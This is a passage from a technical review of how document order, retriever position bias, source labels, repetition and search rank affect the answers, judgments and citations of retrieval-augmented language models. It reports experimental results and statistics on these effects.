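Some evidence from longer contexts goes against Cuconasu and colleagues' result. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gave a model identical excerpts in two orders, one from a standard similarity search and one from a reranker that moved the needed evidence closer to the top. The reranked order produced more accurate answers, with especially large gains when the prompt contained more text. This is consistent with the calculation above, because placement should help when a reranker is good at separating evidence from distractors.

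*Towards Order Fairness* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B answered more accurately and consistently when the most relevant documents were at the start or the end. Cuconasu and colleagues tested a model of the same name and size, and their "best slots" order scored only 0.6 points higher than a random one. The studies used different tasks and documents, and their results may differ because of how often the document in the favored position was the right one.

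*Towards Order Fairness* mainly aimed to train a model to give the same answer regardless of document order. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good answers, made its answers less consistent across orders. A method that rewarded consistency as well as accuracy improved both. A developer who rewards a model only for correct answers could therefore make it more sensitive to document order without noticing.

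The number of retrieved items also matters when they are images. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested four models on questions about charts, moving the chart with the answer through every position among charts without it. The gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, grew with the number of charts:

| Charts in the prompt | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | GPT-4o |
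|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 |

Part of this growth would appear even without a position effect, because the gap between the highest and lowest of 20 noisy scores is usually larger than the gap among three. With a random error of 1 point at each position, which is about what the paper reports, chance would widen the expected gap by 2 points, from 1.7 to 3.7. The measured gaps grew by 4.5 to 10.5 points, so chance explains only part of the growth.

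The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The paper's text gives smaller numbers for the same experiment, from about 2 or 3 points with three charts to between 6 and 8.5 with twenty. The text also includes a formula in which the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of items, but the formula's slopes do not match the table. As the number of charts grew, accuracy fell mainly in the middle positions, much as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests with 10, 20 and 30 documents.

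The experimenters placed the charts by hand, so this result does not show what effect a search engine's mix of good and misleading charts would have. But it suggests that studies of real search results disagree partly because a bad order can do much less harm in a prompt with five passages than in one with twenty.

### Orders chosen for other reasons

Sorting passages by relevance can separate ones that belong together or put them out of order. If they all come from one novel, for example, a character's death may appear before her wedding. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a simple method that restores the passages to their original order in the document. When GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and was given more than 5,000 tokens of text, this method beat two more complicated systems, ReadAgent and RAPTOR, by 2 to 8 points. Those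 systems also process and select the text differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from order.

Developers may also want an order that saves computing time. A server can reuse stored work from an earlier request only up to the point where the two prompts first differ. If two people's searches return the same three documents in different orders, the server must process most of that text again. *CacheWeaver* (2026) rearranges documents to make such reuse more common. In one test with 195 queries, this cut the median processing time by 29 percent compared with keeping the search order.

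Answer quality matched between the two orders in a limited set of checks. *CacheWeaver* states that this result does not prove that order never matters. A developer who wants the time savings would have to check accuracy on their own questions, using enough of them to detect a loss of a few points.

### Documents the search program misses

A model may make little use of a document in the middle of its context, but a search program first has to select that document. Many RAG systems use a *dense retriever*, which turns each document into a single list of numbers, does the same with the question, and returns the documents whose numbers are most similar. If the list that represents a whole document mostly reflects its opening, the retriever may miss an answer further down. In the Marlow Road pool example, a page that begins with three paragraphs about swimming lessons and ends with the Sunday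 hours might never reach the model.

Earlier studies found that most dense retrievers favor documents with the answer near the beginning. The causal mask can't fully explain this bias, because retrievers without one have it too. Training data may also contribute. News articles tend to put the main facts first, and in MS MARCO, a collection that many developers use to train retrievers, the relevant text is mostly near the start of the document.

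Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested this by controlling where the answers were. They divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only one part could answer. Three rerankers each had to rank the intended part as clearly the best match. The researchers then trained eight models on about 41,000 examples each, in four versions. The answers were all at the beginning in one version, all in the middle in another, all at the end in a third, and spread evenly in the fourth.

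All eight models favored the part of the document in which they had seen answers during training. For example, one small Qwen3 model, trained on answers at the beginning, had a retrieval score of 0.672 when the answer started in the first 100 characters and 0.407 when it started after the first 500. After training on answers at the end, the scores were 0.415 and 0.702. (The score is 1 if the right document always comes first and falls as it moves down the list.)

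Answers near the beginning of an article could differ from later ones in content as well as position, so Yu, Han and Park moved the same passage to the beginning, middle and end of its document. For two of the models, moving it changed the average retrieval score by 17 to 38 points out of 100 after skewed training, but by less than 1 point after balanced training. A model trained only on English questions showed the same position preference in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

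### From a missed document to a wrong answer

To find out whether this bias reaches the final answer, Yu, Han and Park built a RAG system and swapped only the retriever, using the four versions of the small Qwen3 model. The model that wrote the answers, the prompt and the collection of 20,233 passages stayed the same. They asked about 12,000 questions, grouped by where the answer starts in its passage. These are the scores when the retriever returned one passage, measured by the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one:

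| Training answers | Characters 0–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | Over 500 | Position sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 52.3 | 49.1 | 42.2 | 37.6 | 36.7 | 28.9 | 0.448 |
| In the middle | 41.7 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.6 | 0.331 |
| At the end | 33.0 | 34.8 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 0.362 |
| Evenly spread | 47.5 | 50.7 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 45.4 | 0.104 |

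Position sensitivity is 1 minus the lowest score divided by the highest, so 0 means position makes no difference. It was 0.104 with balanced training, compared with 0.448 for the worst of the skewed versions. When the retriever returned five passages, the figures were 0.055 and 0.335. Balanced training also gave the highest average score in both cases.

Across the groups, answer quality correlated at above 0.97 with how often the retriever found the right passage. When the retriever missed the right passage, the model scored 12.0 to 14.4, lower than the 16.9 to 19.3 it scored on the same questions with no passages. Yu, Han and Park think the model tended to decline to answer in these cases instead of using its memory.

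The retriever trained on beginnings scored 23 points lower when the answer came after the first 500 characters than when it was in the first 100. In Cuconasu and colleagues' realistic test, reordering five passages never changed accuracy by more than about 3 points. The two results use different measures and questions. Yu, Han and Park also made their skewed retrievers as one-sided as possible, so an ordinary retriever would probably lose less. But if a retriever misses a document, reordering the prompt can't recover it.

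Standard tests can hide this problem or even give higher scores to retrievers that have it. On FEVER, a collection of claims whose evidence is mostly near the start of the document, retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, while those with balanced training averaged 0.357. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, balanced training scored higher, at 0.393 to 0.351. A developer who chose between them by FEVER score would pick a retriever that is worse at finding answers late in a document.

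Keyword search and rerankers are much less sensitive to where the answer is, according to earlier work that Yu, Han and Park cite. But adding a reranker after a dense retriever solves only part of the problem, because the reranker can only sort the passages the retriever has found, which were the first 25 in Cuconasu and colleagues' system.

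## When sources disagree or compete

An experimenter can test which source a model relies on by giving it two documents that support different answers and changing their order. Suppose a pool's timetable gives a closing time of 5 pm and a swimming club's page gives 6 pm. The experimenter asks when the pool closes, swaps the two pages and asks again. If the answer changes from 5 to 6, and would not have changed on a simple rerun, the order of the pages caused the change. A position sweep with one gold document can miss this influence because it tests only whether the model finds the answer, and a model that does so at every position scores 100 percent.

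### Two sources in both orders

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a question with one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no". They defined a paragraph's win rate as how often the model's answer agreed with it when it was paired with opposing paragraphs. Earlier work had shown that order biases such answers, so they calculated the win rate over both orders, which kept order out of their results. Later studies measured the order effect itself.

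Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that document order had a small effect. The study used 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. Llama-3.1-70B first answered each question without documents, then read one document that agreed with its answer and one that disagreed. It was 3.5 percent more likely to keep its answer when the agreeing document came first.

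*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports a much stronger bias toward the first source. The researchers assigned each piece of evidence a share of the credit for an answer, based on how much it changed the output. On conflicts caused by ambiguity, the first piece received 59.0 percent of the credit and the second 28.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, even though the researchers had shuffled the evidence. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 55.2 and 32.2 percent. Shuffling stops the same source from benefiting every time, but it doesn't make a model less sensitive to order.

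### Three names for one capital

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, inserted three incompatible statements into 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. In one example, each statement named a different capital for the invented country Xaltruvia (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith). No answer was correct, and the models could not have learned one in training. The researchers varied the order of the statements, their position in the text, and how often each appeared.

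They report odds ratios. A ratio of 4 for the third statement means the odds of the model choosing it are four times what they would be if it came first. In this table, the middle column is the product of two of their estimates, and the last column is for statements at the start of the text.

| Model | Third statement, all three together at the start | Third statement, all three spaced out near the end | Statement repeated five times |
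|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.12 | 8 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 14 | 63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.22 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.2 | 10 | 8.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, coming third was a large disadvantage when the sources appeared at the start of the text and a large advantage when they appeared near the end. A finding that a model "prefers the first source" may therefore hold for only one layout. The paper's abstract mentions a consistent bias toward recency, but its detailed results show that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the layout.

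Repeating a statement five times helped it in all eight open models, so repetition had a more consistent effect than position. But position sometimes had the larger effect. For Llama-3.3-70B at the start of the text, the first statement had about 4.5 times the odds of the third (1 ÷ 0.22), while five repetitions multiplied the odds by only 2.3.

### Source labels and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models care who a source is. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and other things. The tables in a pair were identical except for one value, such as a date of birth. The models chose between the two values, with and without source labels:

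source preference = probability of value A with labels − probability of value A without labels

If labeling table A as a government record and table B as a social media post raises the probability that the model chooses A from 50 to 65 percent, the source preference is 15 percentage points. The researchers presented the tables in both orders, so a model that always chose the first table would have a source preference of zero.

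Eleven of the 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Models with a stronger position bias tended to have weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), as one would expect if the two influences compete. But Llama-3.1-70B responded to the source labels despite its strong position bias.

Repetition could overturn these preferences. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models' preference shifted toward it by an average of 30.0 points, and all of them favored it over the government's table. Two copies from different users shifted the preference by 33.9 points. Naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.2, so repeating the table mattered far more than adding a second source.

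Naphade's results suggest that the copies needn't be identical. When all the documents opposed its initial answer, DeepSeek-R1-8B changed that answer in 76.5 percent of cases if the documents were paraphrases of one document and in 67.6 percent if they were different documents. Different documents changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer more often when there were only one or two, but paraphrases did so more often when there were more.

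Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred the passages most relevant to the question. These studies measure effects on different scales, so they don't establish a general ranking of order, relevance, source and repetition.

### Models rarely mention the conflict

Kurfalı (2026) uses the term *conflict blindness* for a model that gives one answer without revealing that its sources disagree. This differs from hallucination, because part of the context does support the answer.

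Newer models also have this problem. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted conflicting names, such as those of a band's original singer, into two news articles. With about 25,000 words of news in the context, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 13 of 2,400 responses and only one name in 2,385. With about 1,000 words, it never gave both.

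The prompt partly explains this, since it told the models to answer with only the full name. When the researchers removed that instruction in a smaller test, the models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority. Models can do better when asked directly which side each document supports. In Naphade's study, they detected about 90 percent of conflicts this way. A developer who wants to know about disagreements should therefore ask for them, because a user who sees only one name can't tell that the model might have given the other if the documents had been in a different order.

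### A weight for each rank

With several documents on each side, a single swap no longer shows how much each position matters. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimate a separate weight for each rank. They score a conservative document as +1 and a liberal one as −1, and average the scores at each rank over many questions. The slant of the output is the share of conservative answers minus the share of liberal ones. Their model is

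output slant = w₁ × slant at rank 1 + … + wₖ × slant at rank k + the model's own lean + error

To estimate the weights, they controlled the probability that the document at each rank was conservative. They ran 36 combinations of slants with two documents and 243 with five, then fitted the weights by linear regression.

Suppose the first document has a weight of 0.4, the second has a weight of 0.2, and the model's own lean is −0.1, which is slightly liberal. With the conservative document first, the slant is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, or 55 conservative answers and 45 liberal ones out of 100. With the liberal document first, the slant is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, or 35 conservative answers and 65 liberal ones. Averaging the two orders gives −0.1, which removes the effect of order but leaves the model's own lean.

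On political questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave more weight to early documents, Mistral 7B gave more to documents at both ends, and Qwen 2.5 7B spread its weight more evenly. On questions where the possible answers were a man and a woman, Qwen favored later documents. The weight of any one position shrank as the number of documents grew. With five documents, some weights on these man-or-woman questions were negative, meaning that a document in that position was associated with a slight shift toward the answer it didn't support.

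The formula predicted political slant well for combinations left out of the fitting, explaining 90 to 99 percent of the variation. It explained only 40 percent for Gemma on the gender questions with five documents. Gemma often refused to answer these, and a refusal counts as zero slant. The formula also assumes that each document's influence is independent of the others. Schuster and colleagues' results on repetition suggest this assumption could fail when several documents make the same claim.

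### The swap test for model judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The two answers compete to be picked, much as conflicting sources compete to determine a model's response. In the *swap test*, the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a *position flip* as a change in the judge's preference when the two answers swap places. The reversal rate is the share of pairs that flip.

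Suppose a judge compares answers from systems X and Y on 100 questions:

| Pairs | Winner with X first | Winner with Y first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | X | X |
| 20 | Y | Y |
| 34 | X | Y |
| 6 | Y | X |

The judge changes its verdict on 34 + 6 = 40 pairs, so the reversal rate is 40 percent. X wins 74 comparisons when it comes first and 46 when it comes second. A developer who used a single order could conclude either that X is much better or that Y is slightly better. Averaging the two orders gives X a win rate of 60 percent and cancels out the advantage of coming first, because each system has it equally often.

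The averaged figure is less precise because, as *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) points out, each flipped pair counts as a tie and pulls the result toward 50 percent. Among the 60 pairs with a consistent verdict, X wins 67 percent. If one answer in a flipped pair really is better, the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders, so flips don't show that either order is less accurate overall.

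The reversal rate doesn't show the direction of the bias. If the 40 flips were split evenly between the first and second candidate, neither position would have an advantage, but the rate would still be 40 percent. Some flips may also be random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore distinguishes position bias from a judge's consistency when the same pair is repeated in the same order. In older results that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyzes, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 percent of the time in one run of a comparison and 49 percent in another on the same day.

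### How often judges reverse

In the same analysis, older judges showed strong position bias, choosing the first text between 10.9 and 92.3 percent of the time, depending on the judge and the texts. In the four sets of results with enough detail, the judge's choice depended on the order of the texts for about 41 percent of the items.

More capable judges usually reverse less often. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the reversal rate was 32.0 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7 to 14.7 percent for models from MiniMax. Across eight judges, accuracy and reversal rate had a correlation of −0.96, although this comes from a single dataset.

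*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that position bias has almost disappeared from the newest language-model judges. None of the five from 2026 scored above 6 on the paper's measure of this bias. Eight typed decision models, a different kind of automatic judge, were still clearly biased, and one of the least biased scored 8.

Other biases can remain after position bias is eliminated. All five of the 2026 language-model judges had a bias related to answer length. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favored responses labeled as coming from 2025 over those labeled 1950, and their explanations never mentioned the labels. Averaging over both orders does not remove such preferences, because the label moves with the response.

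Position matters more in longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked from lists of up to 160 candidates. As the lists grew, the models increasingly chose candidates near the start, although the correct ones were evenly spread. A test with reversed numbering suggested that the models were responding to the order of the candidates rather than favoring low numbers.

The effect of position can depend on language, even with four answer options. On the Chinese version of Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst positions was still 20.8 points with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 3.6 in English.

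### When order decides

Order has the most influence when the options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated in choices between options that the model valued about equally. A simple model shows why. Let d be how much better the evidence for one option is, and let b be the advantage of coming first. The probability of choosing that option when it comes first is

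1 ÷ (1 + e^−(d + b))

and b becomes −b when it comes second. With b = 0.5 and equal evidence (d = 0), swapping the options changes the probability from 62 to 38 percent. If the evidence is clearly better (d = 3), the same swap changes it only from 97 to 92 percent.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that when models have to choose between options, they learn to express indifference by choosing based on position. In its tests, averaging over both orders gave better predictions of held-out choices. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because averaging would also improve predictions if the model simply had a bias toward one position.

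Near-ties may also help explain why recent results differ so much. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve, a question with no obvious right answer. Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed nearly half of their decisive choices when the options changed places, far more than the low scores of the 2026 judges would suggest. But order barely affected GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B on the same questions, so the models themselves must differ too.

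## How rank affects citation

Sources that agree can still compete, because an answer engine (a search assistant that writes an answer with links) cites only some of the pages it reads. Three studies from 2026 measured how much a higher place in the list helps a page get cited, and the effect ranged from none to nearly decisive. Selvam and Ghosh swapped pairs of pages in recorded searches by GPT-5.4. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, moved eight sources through every position for two small models. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models two nearly identical product reviews and recorded which one they cited first.

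| Model | What the model read | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Live search results | Rank 1 and rank 5 | Cited 85.1% and 42.8% of pages |
| GPT-5.4 | Recorded searches with two pages swapped | Higher and lower position | 7.9 points in one set of pairs, 0.0 in another |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Live search results | Rank 1 and ranks 11–20 | Cited 43.8% and 3.5% of pages |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Eight sources, rotated | First and last | Cited 60% and 43% of the time |
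| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Eight sources, rotated | Every position | Cited 57–59% of the time |
| Six models | Two near-identical reviews | First and second | First citation almost always to the first |

The two live-search rows mix position with quality. The other rows come from experiments that control the order, but they still disagree.

### Replaying a frozen search

Reordering the results of a live search can change what the agent searches for next. Selvam and Ghosh avoided this with a *frozen replay*, in which they swapped two pages in a saved conversation and had GPT-5.4 write only the final answer again. Software compared the altered conversation with the original and stopped the trial if anything else had changed. The results carried no rank numbers or relevance scores, so the model could tell a page's rank only from its place in the list.

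The people and programs that chose the pairs did not see the ranks or the citations, so they could not favor pages whose citations seemed likely to change with rank. A human reviewer later confirmed that both pages supported the same fact in 103 of the 113 pairs. In those 103 pairs, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by 9.6 percentage points.

One query was about whether an infrequent traveler should use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry, two ways to get through US border checks faster. The pair was two pages from the US border agency's website, ranked first and fifth, and both gave the $120 price of Global Entry. GPT-5.4 did not cite the Global Entry page when it was fifth, but cited it once when the researchers moved it to first. The other page received five to seven citations in either order. A move from fifth to first is the longest possible in a list of five, and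 most pairs showed no such change.

### Sixteen tests and one held-out check

Some queries were about the same fact, so the 113 pairs formed 89 independent groups. Selvam and Ghosh calculated a 95 percent interval by drawing groups at random from these 89, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average effect 20,000 times. The interval for the 7.9-point effect ran from 1.1 to 14.9 points, and a separate test gave a p-value of 0.035.

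However, this was one of 16 secondary tests. Even with no real effects, 16 independent tests have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The researchers therefore used the *Holm correction*, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 16, the next smallest by 15, and so on. The p-value for rank was the seventh smallest, so it was multiplied by 10, giving a corrected value of 0.35.

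A corrected p-value of 0.35 does not show that the effect is zero. The 56 held-out pairs are more informative, with an effect of 0.0 points and an interval from −5.4 to 5.4. The two results are compatible, because the difference between them has a margin of error of almost 9 points. If they are independent and measure the same effect, their precision-weighted average is about 3 points, with an interval from −1 to 7. They may measure slightly different effects, however, because one page in each pair in the main run was a rewrite of about half the original length, while the held-out pairs kept the original text.

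One result about rank held after the correction. When the rewritten page had headings and lists, it received 48.4 percent of its pair's citations in the higher position and 37.9 percent in the lower one. Position may therefore affect a page's share of the citations more than whether it is cited at all. But this comparison excludes groups in which the model cited neither page in one of the orders, so the model's citations partly determined which groups were included.

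### A fairer comparison with the rank gap

The raw gap of 42.3 points is between ranks 1 and 5, but the average swap moved a page by only two places. A fairer benchmark is the difference in raw citation rate between the two ranks in each swapped pair. This is 85.1 − 66.0 = 19.1 points for ranks 1 and 2, and 54.0 − 49.8 = 4.2 points for ranks 3 and 4. The average over all 113 pairs is 20.4 points, which is how large the swap effect should have been if position explained the entire rank gap.

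The measured 7.9 points are 39 percent of this benchmark, and the weighted average of 3 points is 15 percent. Even the top of the held-out interval, 5.4 points, is only about a quarter. These shares could be somewhat too low, because the rank gap may be smaller among useful pages alone. Every page in a pair contained a needed fact, but the raw rates include pages that did not.

Rank 1 may also matter more than the other ranks. Swaps involving rank 1 had an effect of 16.0 points, compared with −4.4 to 6.0 points for swaps further down. The longest swaps, between ranks 1 and 5, had an effect of 30.0 points in the main run but 0.0 in the held-out pairs. With only ten such pairs in one set and nine in the other, these last results are weak evidence.

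### Noise in one answer and in many

When Selvam and Ghosh repeated identical input, GPT-5.4 reversed 18 of 120 citation decisions (15 percent). The page lost its citation in 12 of those 18 reruns and gained one in 6. The number of citations stayed exactly the same in only 62 percent of reruns.

They also estimated how much this randomness widens their intervals. In their comparison of two page formats, it accounted for about 45 percent of the variance between groups, and the rest came from real differences between groups. Generating four answers per condition instead of one would divide the random part by four and reduce the total variance by a third, about as much as having 50 percent more groups would. When an experimenter can generate more answers, it is therefore better to add new questions before repeating existing ones.

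Live search adds further variation because the engine may read different pages each time. *Jaccard similarity* measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both. Two answers that each cite six sources, four of them shared, score 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. *From Stochastic to Stable* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same query scored on average about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

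Much of this variation probably starts before the model writes anything. In Chen and Koudas's tests, GPT-5.4 nano wrote new search queries for every answer. The queries from two runs on the same day had a similarity of only 0.027, compared with 0.15 for the cited pages. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 80 queries 20 times on two versions of ChatGPT's website. Of the pages that appeared in the search results, between 41 and 45 percent appeared in only one of the 20 runs.

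*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) distinguishes the randomness of the engine from the imprecision of a small sample. If an engine cites a page in half of its answers to a question, a sample of 20 answers has a margin of error of 22 percentage points, which is larger than any of the average position effects measured with different pages. With 100 answers, the margin is 10 points.

An estimate based on repeated measurements can still be out of date within months if the engine changes. Chen and Koudas collected answers daily for 90 days and counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days. The two counts had a correlation of 0.82, so most of the differences between pages were not due to daily chance. But among pages of the same website, GPT-5.4 nano's citations in one two-week period shared only 40 percent of their variation with its citations two weeks later, and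 14 percent with those ten weeks later.

### Rotating eight sources

Chen and Koudas mainly studied questions about home internet service in the United States. They sent 651 of them to GPT-5.4 nano with web search, 13 times each, and recorded the ranked list of pages its search returned. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages at rank 1, 12.2 percent at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5 percent at ranks 11 to 20. In a smaller set of questions about business software, the rates were 57.1 percent at rank 1 and 8.3 percent at ranks 11 to 20.

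To isolate the effect of position, the experiment showed the model the same eight sources in eight different orders for each of 100 questions. Each source appeared as a title and three relevant paragraphs. Rotating the list put each source in each position once, so differences in source quality canceled out.

GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source 17.6 points more often when it was first than when it was last (interval 15.1 to 20.3). For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the difference was −0.4 points (interval −2.3 to 1.6). This is much stronger evidence than the pair swaps because it comes from 9,600 answers. However, a third of the prompts gave each source a rank label that matched its position, so GPT-5.4 nano may have responded partly to the labels.

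The results for the two OpenAI models are closer than they look. The 17.6-point difference between first and last in a list of eight is spread over seven places, or about 2.5 points per place. The effect in Selvam and Ghosh's main run was about 4 points per place, and the weighted average of their two runs is about 1.5. Although a position effect may not grow evenly with distance, and the models and texts differed, these figures give no clear sign that GPT-5.4 nano is more sensitive to order than GPT-5.4.

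How much of GPT-5.4 nano's live rank gap does position explain? Percentage points are hard to compare here, because the model cited about half of the sources in the rotation test and only 3 of 26 in live search. Odds, the chance of a citation divided by the chance of none, are better suited:

- rotation, first and last of eight: (0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.43 ÷ 0.57) ≈ 2.0
- live search, rank 1 and ranks 6–10: (0.438 ÷ 0.562) ÷ (0.122 ÷ 0.878) ≈ 5.6

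If position also doubles the odds of citation in live search, other differences account for the remaining factor of 2.8. Position then accounts for about 40 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up. The gap between rank 1 and ranks 11 to 20 is more than 20-fold, but the rotation test did not cover positions that far down.

Factors other than position and quality could also explain the link between rank and citation. Pages that several of the model's searches returned had 10.8 times the odds of a citation. At equal rank, pages from the companies' own websites had 1.71 times the odds of other pages, and Reddit threads had 0.30 times. The original search rank still predicted citations after the rotation, when it no longer matched the page's position.

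Gemini's live gap can't be divided this way because its interface lists the sources it used without ranking them. The rotation test shows only that when Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was given eight sources, their order didn't affect which ones it chose.

### Two near-identical reviews

Vishwakarma and colleagues ran 252,000 trials to find out which features of a page lead a language model to cite it first. They started from 100 product reviews, replaced the real brands with invented ones, and had GPT-4o write pairs of versions that differed in one feature, such as whether the price was included. In the test of position, the versions were meant to differ only in which came first. Each model answered 1,200 times, with five runs for each of three wordings of the question in 80 scenarios.

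In a typical scenario, the estimated odds that the first citation went to the first source were 1,795 to 1 for GPT-5 Mini (a probability of 99.9 percent) and higher for the other five models. The paper gives four of the estimates only as "more than 10,000", because statistical models can't estimate odds precisely when one outcome almost never happens. The fit for Gemini 2.5 Flash also came with a warning that it might be unreliable.

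The study has other weaknesses. The researchers write in the methods section that they tested GPT-5-Nano, but the results table has a column for GPT-5 instead, so it is unclear which model had odds of 2,002 to 1. They also write that four features had odds ratios above 100 in all six models, but the table shows this for only two, topic and position. The researchers work for Sprinklr, a marketing-software company that tested the resulting checklist internally. That is a reason to read their practical advice with care, though it wouldn't obviously bias them toward finding a large position effect. Chen and Koudas also run a service that monitors citations.

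The researchers swapped the two versions in the other 17 tests, but not in the position test. If GPT-4o tended to write the first version slightly better, the result would include that advantage. The advantage is unlikely to explain much of the result, because even deliberately removing the evidence for a review's claims produced odds ratios of only 2 to 6 for the three GPT models. An accidental difference in wording could hardly produce the position test's odds ratio of 1,795.

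The effect is probably real, then, but it could come from the unusual set-up in three ways.

**The measure.** A model that always cites both sources, in the order it read them, would give the first source every first citation. Its citation rate would be 100 percent for both, with no position effect at all. However, 86.4 percent of the answers in the study had only one distinct link, 10.5 percent had two or more, and 3.1 percent had none. If the first source always won the first citation, it would appear in about 97 percent of answers and the second source in at most about 10 percent. The measure therefore explains little of the result, assuming that the position test had a similar share of answers with one link. (The paper gives these shares for all 18 tests together.)

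When an answer has one link, only one of two pages can be cited, so a slight but consistent preference for the first source decides every case. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, GPT-5.4 was instructed to cite a source for every factual sentence and typically cited six documents per answer, so both pages in a pair could be cited and their order often made no difference.

When two reviews are nearly identical, the model has no basis other than order for choosing between them and little reason to link to both. As with conflicting sources, order has the most influence when the options are nearly equal. The other tests in the same study support this. When one source was about the right product and the other was not, all six models strongly favored the relevant one after adjustment for order, so a large difference in content can outweigh position.

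The second and third explanations probably work together, since a model is more likely to give only one link when the pages are nearly identical. Nobody has separated their effects. An experimenter could do so by asking the model for every source that supports its answer, or by keeping the one-link limit and using pages that differ in substance.

An older study found an effect between the extremes. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) moved one of up to ten different documents to the top of the list and measured how much earlier GPT-4o mini cited it. The average gain was 2.8 places for retail products, 0.9 for web questions and 0.7 for news. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest gains from moving a document were 1.6, 0.4 and 0.3 places. Order clearly affected citation even when the documents differed, but did not fully determine it.

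The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) names relevance and position as the two most robust influences on citation. For position, it cites these two studies, but both measured how early a model cites a source, which is weaker evidence about whether a model cites a page at all.

### Position, quality and the model

In *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) compared ten models that received the same five sources in the same order. They calculated each source's share from the number of words in the answer that cited it, giving more weight to sentences earlier in the answer. The first source received 23.4 percent on average and the fifth received 16.4 percent, compared with 20 percent under an even split. They did not report rotating the sources, so the 7-point gap may partly reflect differences in source quality.

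In that test, a source's position was a poor predictor of how much a model cited it. Ranking the five sources by position alone had a correlation of 0.13 with a model's actual citation shares, while ranking them by the average share that other models gave them had a correlation of 0.70. The models therefore agreed about the sources far more than a shared preference for early positions can explain. Bajemon and Rochet work for a company that sells services for improving visibility in AI answers, but finding that position matters little gives them no obvious advantage.

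ChatGPT's website also showed a weaker link between rank and citation than GPT-5.4 nano did. When Jiang and colleagues compared cited and uncited pages from the same run, the cited page ranked higher in about 56 percent of comparisons for the GPT-5.3 version and 62 percent for GPT-5.5, where 50 percent would mean no relationship. Pages beyond position 15 had citation rates of 24 and 19 percent, respectively. These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-5.4 nano's 3.5 percent, because Jiang and colleagues also counted supporting pages attached to a cited source as cited, even when the user saw no separate link to them.

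For GPT-5.4, position probably explains between 0 and 40 percent of the observed rank gap, and the best single estimate is about 15 percent. For GPT-5.4 nano, it explains roughly 40 percent of the gap between the first result and those at ranks 6 to 10. Most of the gap for both models comes from other factors, including how well a page fits the question, what kind of website it is on and how many searches return it. Not all of these factors measure a page's quality.

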